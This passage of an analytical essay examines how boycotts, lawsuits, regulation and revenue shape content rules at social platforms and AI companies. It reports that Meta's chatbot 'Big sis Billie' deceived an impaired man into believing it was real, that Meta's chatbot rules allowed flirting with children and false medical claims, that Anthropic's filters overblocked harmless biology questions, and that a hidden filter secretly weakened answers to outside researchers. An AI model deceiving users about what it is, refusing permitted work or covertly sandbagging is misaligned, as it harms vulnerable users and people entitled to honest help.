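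X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several advertisers in August 2024, three weeks after a report by the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM, the federation's brand-safety initiative, of coordinated demonetisation. The federation closed GARM within days of the suit. In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* explains that, in her view, X hadn't described a harm that antitrust law covers, even if the advertisers had organised a boycott. X hadn't alleged that the advertisers meant to help a rival platform corner the market, or that they had tried to stop other companies from advertising on X. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the advertisers colluded.

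X has appealed. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that members of a trade association who bargain together directly harm the company they bargain with, so no rival needs to be involved. The Justice Department has also sided with X against ten advertisers, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The brands say X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Elon Musk bought it, as Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports. The federation settled with X in July 2026 and promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026).

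The FTC has had more success than X. Omnicom and IPG accepted restrictions in September 2025 so that they could merge, and WPP, Publicis and Dentsu agreed to similar orders in April 2026. Havas followed, and the FTC now has orders against all six of the largest agency groups. The orders bar them from agreeing with each other on common brand safety standards. Because the agencies settled, no court has tested the evidence of collusion.

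NewsGuard is challenging the condition on the Omnicom merger. In October 2026 its lawyer told appeal judges that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private companies, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Each side in these disputes accuses the other of suppressing speech. The FTC's orders leave each advertiser free to avoid any content it chooses, so they may lead to more varied standards without ending brand safety.

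### What happened when platforms loosened their rules

After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he fired much of its safety staff, restored banned accounts and relaxed some rules. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey et al., 2025) measured hate speech on the platform from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and likes on hateful posts doubled. But the rise began just before Musk took over, and the researchers say they can't attribute it to any particular policy.

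Advertisers left quickly. X claimed in a lawsuit that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising in November and December 2022 and that dozens more cut their spending. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The rules were only one possible reason, since X had also lost many of the staff who sold ads, and Musk's own posts alarmed some brands. In November 2023 he publicly told advertisers who had left to go fuck themselves, which probably made them less likely to return.

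Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. It ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States, allowed more insulting statements about groups such as immigrants and transgender people, and stopped using automated detection for many less serious violations. Meta reported small increases in harmful content on Facebook in the first quarter. Violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 views in every 10,000 to about 9, and bullying rose from 6 or 7 to 7 or 8. Meta also reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, which was one of its stated aims.

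These figures can't show whether users saw more hate, because Meta counts only content that breaks its current rules. If a platform stops banning an insult, people can post it twice as often without any increase in the measured rate. To find out, researchers would have to apply the old rules to posts from before and after the change.

Meta's revenue grew by more than a fifth in 2025, but Meta also improved its ad targeting and the whole market was growing, so the growth can't be attributed to its looser rules. Still, advertisers clearly didn't punish Meta as they had punished X. Meta depends less on famous brands than X does, which also explains why the 2020 boycott had so little effect on its revenue. It had also told advertisers that they would keep their brand safety tools. Users therefore lost some protection while advertisers kept theirs, as the critics' account predicts.

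The account explains Meta's reasons for the change less well. No boycott preceded it, and advertisers hadn't asked for looser rules. Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, was about to return to the White House. Political pressure also threatens the company, so one could stretch the definition of drift to include this case, but a definition that covers every kind of pressure would no longer explain much about advertisers.

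Case histories like these can show that a rule changed after a boycott, and sometimes, as with Tumblr, that a company had planned the change before the event that seemed to cause it, but not what the platform would have done otherwise. People also remember boycotts that were followed by new rules better than those that achieved nothing, which makes advertisers look more powerful than they are.

Comparing platforms would give better evidence of whether advertisers drive the rules. Copies of the Christchurch video spread across Facebook, YouTube and Twitter at the same time, and the three companies relied to different degrees on advertising from large brands. If advertisers drive the rules, the company that relied on them most should have tightened its rules fastest. Three companies are too few to be conclusive, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison over many scandals, including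 ones that advertisers ignored.

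## What AI companies' rules and product decisions show

Platforms have been through two decades of boycotts, lawsuits and leaks, while most comparable decisions by AI companies date from the past few years. But AI companies have explained enough of these decisions, sometimes only after reporters asked, to sort them by who would be worse off if the company dropped the restriction. For example, dropping a weapons filter would hurt strangers, and dropping a filter on cartoon characters would hurt the studio that owns them. Many restrictions protect several parties, so the table sorts each by the main one.

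| Mainly protects | Decision | Date | Trigger | Stated reason | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties | X stops Grok putting real people in revealing clothing | Jan 2026 | Sexualised images spread on X | Preventing abuse | Explicit images on Grok's own site and app |
| Third parties | Anthropic sends almost all biology questions on Fable 5 to a weaker model | June 2026 | Launch of a stronger model | Risk of bioweapons | Everyday biology, after a change in August |
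| Third parties | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Nov 2026 | Its own view of its misuse filters | Filters not good enough for stronger models | Models already on sale |
| Users | Meta deletes a rule that let chatbots flirt with children | Aug 2025 | Questions from Reuters | The rule was an error | False information, romance with adults |
| Users | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Nov 2025 | Lawsuits and regulators' questions | Concern about effects on teenagers | Minors who pass as adults |
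| Users | OpenAI shows no ads near health, mental health or politics | Jan 2026 | Plans to carry ads | Keeping users' trust | Ads near other topics |
| Rights holders | OpenAI tightens limits on characters and likenesses in Sora | Oct 2025 | Complaints from owners and families | Giving them more control | Historical figures whose families haven't objected |
| The company | ChatGPT breaks off at certain people's names | Late 2024 | Probably complaints about false claims | One name flagged by mistake | False claims about other people |
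| The company | Anthropic's flat-price plans stop covering outside tools | Apr 2026 | Heavy automated use | Plans not designed for it | The same requests at pay-per-use prices |

### Protecting the company and rights holders

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and fixed the problem. ChatGPT also stopped at several other names, which OpenAI did not explain at the time. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue for defamation because ChatGPT called him a convicted criminal, when he had helped expose the crime. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment.

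The most likely explanation is an output filter that checks answers against a list of names. Such a filter costs almost nothing to run and makes the same person less likely to complain twice. But it leaves the model just as inaccurate about everyone else, and it cuts off harmless answers about other people who share a listed name.

Rights holders also got a quick response. When OpenAI launched the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, studios had to object if they didn't want their characters in users' videos. Three days later, when the app was full of famous cartoon characters, chief executive Sam Altman promised owners more control, with a system closer to prior permission. OpenAI then paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, because users had made disrespectful ones.

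In the threshold formula, H, the company's own loss from a harmful answer, is high in these cases. A studio can easily recognise its characters and has lawyers ready, whereas someone who loses money to a chatbot-written scam letter usually doesn't know a chatbot was involved.

AI companies block some uses because of their cost, regardless of what the user asks. In April 2026 Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover use through outside tools such as OpenClaw, a program that can keep an AI agent working around the clock. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and the agent uses $100 of computing (both figures are invented), the company loses money even if every request is harmless. Customers could still send the same requests if they paid for each one, so danger clearly wasn't the reason, and Anthropic didn't claim it was.

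Filters that stop people from copying or building AI models are harder to classify. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic warned that the copied models might lack Claude's safeguards, but it would also lose customers to them.

Anthropic's hidden filter on AI development in Fable 5 has the same ambiguity. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, describes it as a limit on using the model to create competing models. *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (The News International, 2026) reports that it made the model less capable for people working on training pipelines and chip designs, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis was among those who called it "secret sabotage". Such a filter has a safety rationale,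 since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for limits on using AI to build more capable AI. But Anthropic uses its own models for this work, and the filter slowed only outsiders. Hiding the filter may have made it harder to evade, but it also left honest researchers unable to tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best attempt.

### Where revenue and harm pull apart

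Meta's chatbot rules are the closest AI equivalent to its leaked advertising documents. In August 2025 Reuters described *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta offers these chatbots to users aged 13 and older, and the document allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. After Reuters asked about the passage, Meta deleted it and called it erroneous.

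Meta's chatbots weren't allowed to give definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend", but they could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Banning "I recommend" may help Meta in court, but it does little for a patient who believes the claim about crystals. For a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the document proposed a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead. That rule protects Swift from abuse and Meta from legal action. Reuters chose which examples to quote, so they can't show how the whole document balances protecting people with protecting the company.

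Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's wish to increase engagement. Two people said Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta didn't comment on this.

The document also didn't restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or suggesting meeting. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose thinking had declined after a stroke, set out to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had insisted it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and died. Meta's rules allowed those messages, so a more accurate filter wouldn't have stopped them. Its advertising rules likewise allowed most of the scams that police in Singapore reported.

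X first responded to the sexualised images Grok was producing by limiting image generation by Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026. The British prime minister's office said this made creating unlawful images a premium service. X argued that it could more easily hold paying users to account, which is a reasonable point, but the measure also earned money from anyone it didn't deter, like Meta's "penalty bids" for suspected scammers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. X did not extend its ban on digitally undressing real people to subscribers until after these actions, so the threat of losing access to whole countries probably mattered more than the first complaints.

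Other companies have given up revenue from sex and companionship. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. OpenAI postponed it more than once, saying other work came first, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The company said they made up less than 10% of its users. By then the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida had sued it over his suicide, so the change may also have saved the company the cost of further lawsuits.

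### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It said it wouldn't show ads to people it believed were under 18 or place them near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. It also said that ads wouldn't influence answers and that it didn't design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spent on it.

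To keep these promises, OpenAI has to classify each conversation by topic before placing an ad. Wrongly blocking an ad loses OpenAI only the revenue from that ad, while missing a sensitive conversation could put a loan offer beside a message about suicide, so a low threshold for blocking ads makes commercial sense. The exclusion protects users from sales pitches when they are vulnerable, and it protects advertisers' brands. It doesn't make ChatGPT's answers on those topics safer, but it removes one incentive to prolong a conversation about someone's despair, since OpenAI earns nothing from ads during it and still pays for the computing.

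Ads change how much a free user is worth to the company. In the earlier example, a free user was worth 1.1 per answer, and the company's threshold was about 0.9%. If ads raise that value to 1.5 and the costs stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.5/11.5, or about 4.3%. The company then has a reason to block fewer harmless requests from free users and to let more harmful ones through. An AI service with ads starts to resemble the advertising platforms in the economic models.

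### Filters that lose money

Filters against biological and chemical weapons are the best evidence that companies don't choose what to block for purely commercial reasons. No advertiser demands these filters, and they most annoy scientists who pay to use the models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions at launch. Since real attempts at misuse are rare, most of those sessions were probably harmless.

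*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overblocking became a running joke among users, and that one observer said the model still refused to explain how babies are made. Amodei has said that rivals sometimes use the strict biology filters as a selling point against Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The filters were one of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Another was to limit its Mythos-class models to a small group of cyber defence partners between February and June 2026, while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

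It is less clear how much harm the biology filters prevent. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports Anthropic's own account, which outsiders can't easily check. In October, Amodei was more cautious and spoke only of "possible" attempts.

A sceptic can still find commercial reasons for a crude filter, such as the earlier launch it made possible. Governments can also take a product off the market. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted American export controls, and that the models returned in July with a classifier that blocks it. Losing its best model could hurt a company more than most fines. But the controls came after the June launch and concerned cyberattacks, so they can explain the biology filter only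 if Anthropic expected something similar.

Liability explains even less of it. If an attack did $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion (again, invented figures), the company would pay for at most a tenth of the damage, because courts can't collect more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the disasters that weapons filters are meant to prevent. A company that cared only about money would still want such a filter, but a weaker one than society needs.

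### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay describes several separate measures, which news reports treated as one. Only the pause on general release of new frontier models depends directly on filters. Anthropic had already begun that pause, which was to last until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It found that these "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The delay of at least six weeks applies to training the next model.

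Amodei says this is one of many times that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A company that can't sell its newest model to the general public loses income for as long as the pause lasts, while its competitors keep selling theirs. Anthropic will also have fewer people working on models it could sell, because it is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build them to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

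Critics suspect that a reputation for caution is worth money. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and argues that the company's talk of slowing the frontier protects it from competitors. He was writing in September about Amodei's previous essay, but his argument also applies to the pause. The timing supports it, because an announcement about safety was good public relations in November, whatever the motive. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day trading began, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

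Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't expect the delays to cost much, or thought the gain in reputation would outweigh the cost. The evidence is weak, though, because rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend and may also have moved the price. A share price also can't show why executives made a decision, since people sometimes profit from doing the right thing.

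*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) falls between these two positions. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by outside pressure in ways that aren't obvious. The record of its filters fits that description better than either extreme. The biology filter is stronger evidence of sincerity than the pause, because the filter was only a nuisance to most customers, whereas Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also asked for new laws.

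If a rival releases a much better model and Anthropic still holds its own back because the classifiers aren't ready, reputation will be a less convincing explanation. Outsiders may be able to check whether the classifiers are ready, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would need to know what standard the classifiers have to meet and be free to publish their results.

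### Laws, lawsuits and business customers

Disclosure laws raise H by making outsiders more likely to hear about a failure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would therefore cover a disastrous failure of a weapons filter, but not a chatbot that flirted with a child or helped with an ordinary scam. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the law works mainly through publicity.

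Laws on companion chatbots cover some of the smaller harms. New York requires the chatbots to tell users that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. A California law, SB 243, also requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If 100,000 users each won a claim, the operator would owe at least $100 million.

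Lawsuits have had mixed results. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case against Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, to go ahead, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. But in May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes. If other courts follow that reasoning, a disclaimer will often be a cheaper defence than a better filter. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want new regulation to leave existing liability in place, though neither thinks liability is enough by itself.

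Business customers push for both stricter and looser filters, because they dislike both embarrassing answers and having legitimate requests blocked. Contracts can resolve some of this conflict. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the AI's output, provided they use the built-in filters. Customers who switch the filters off take on the risk themselves, so they have a financial reason to keep them on, but only to prevent harm to rights holders who might sue.

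A company can also check the customer instead of the request. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If this works, the company can keep a strict filter for the public without losing its most valuable specialist customers. The scheme depends on how carefully the company vets these customers, and a large contract gives it an incentive to vet less carefully.

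### Hosts and authors

AI companies differ from platforms mainly in that their own products write the harmful text. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' rules on speech at Stanford, told Reuters that producing troubling material is morally and technically different from hosting a user's post of it, even if the law doesn't yet reflect that. Section 230 probably protects a company much less when its model writes the words than when it hosts users' posts, though higher courts haven't settled the question. An AI company therefore risks more than a platform does for the same harm, and has a stronger commercial reason to filter.

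An AI company also has more options than a platform, which mostly has to leave a post up, hide it or take it down. A chatbot can leave out the dangerous detail, pass the question to a weaker model or change part of a requested picture. A partial answer disappoints the user less than a refusal, so each wrong block does less harm and the company can set a lower threshold for blocking.

Computing costs also give companies a reason to be cautious when users pay a flat fee, because each refusal saves money. But the saving depends on a request's length, not its danger, so refusing a long question about tax saves more than refusing a short one about poison. The saving also matters less to a company such as Meta, which offers its chatbots free and can earn money later from the attention they attract.

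Because conversations with chatbots are private, researchers can't search them for what the filters missed, as they can with posts on a platform. The public learned what Big sis Billie had told Wongbandue only because his family opened his phone and gave the messages to a reporter.
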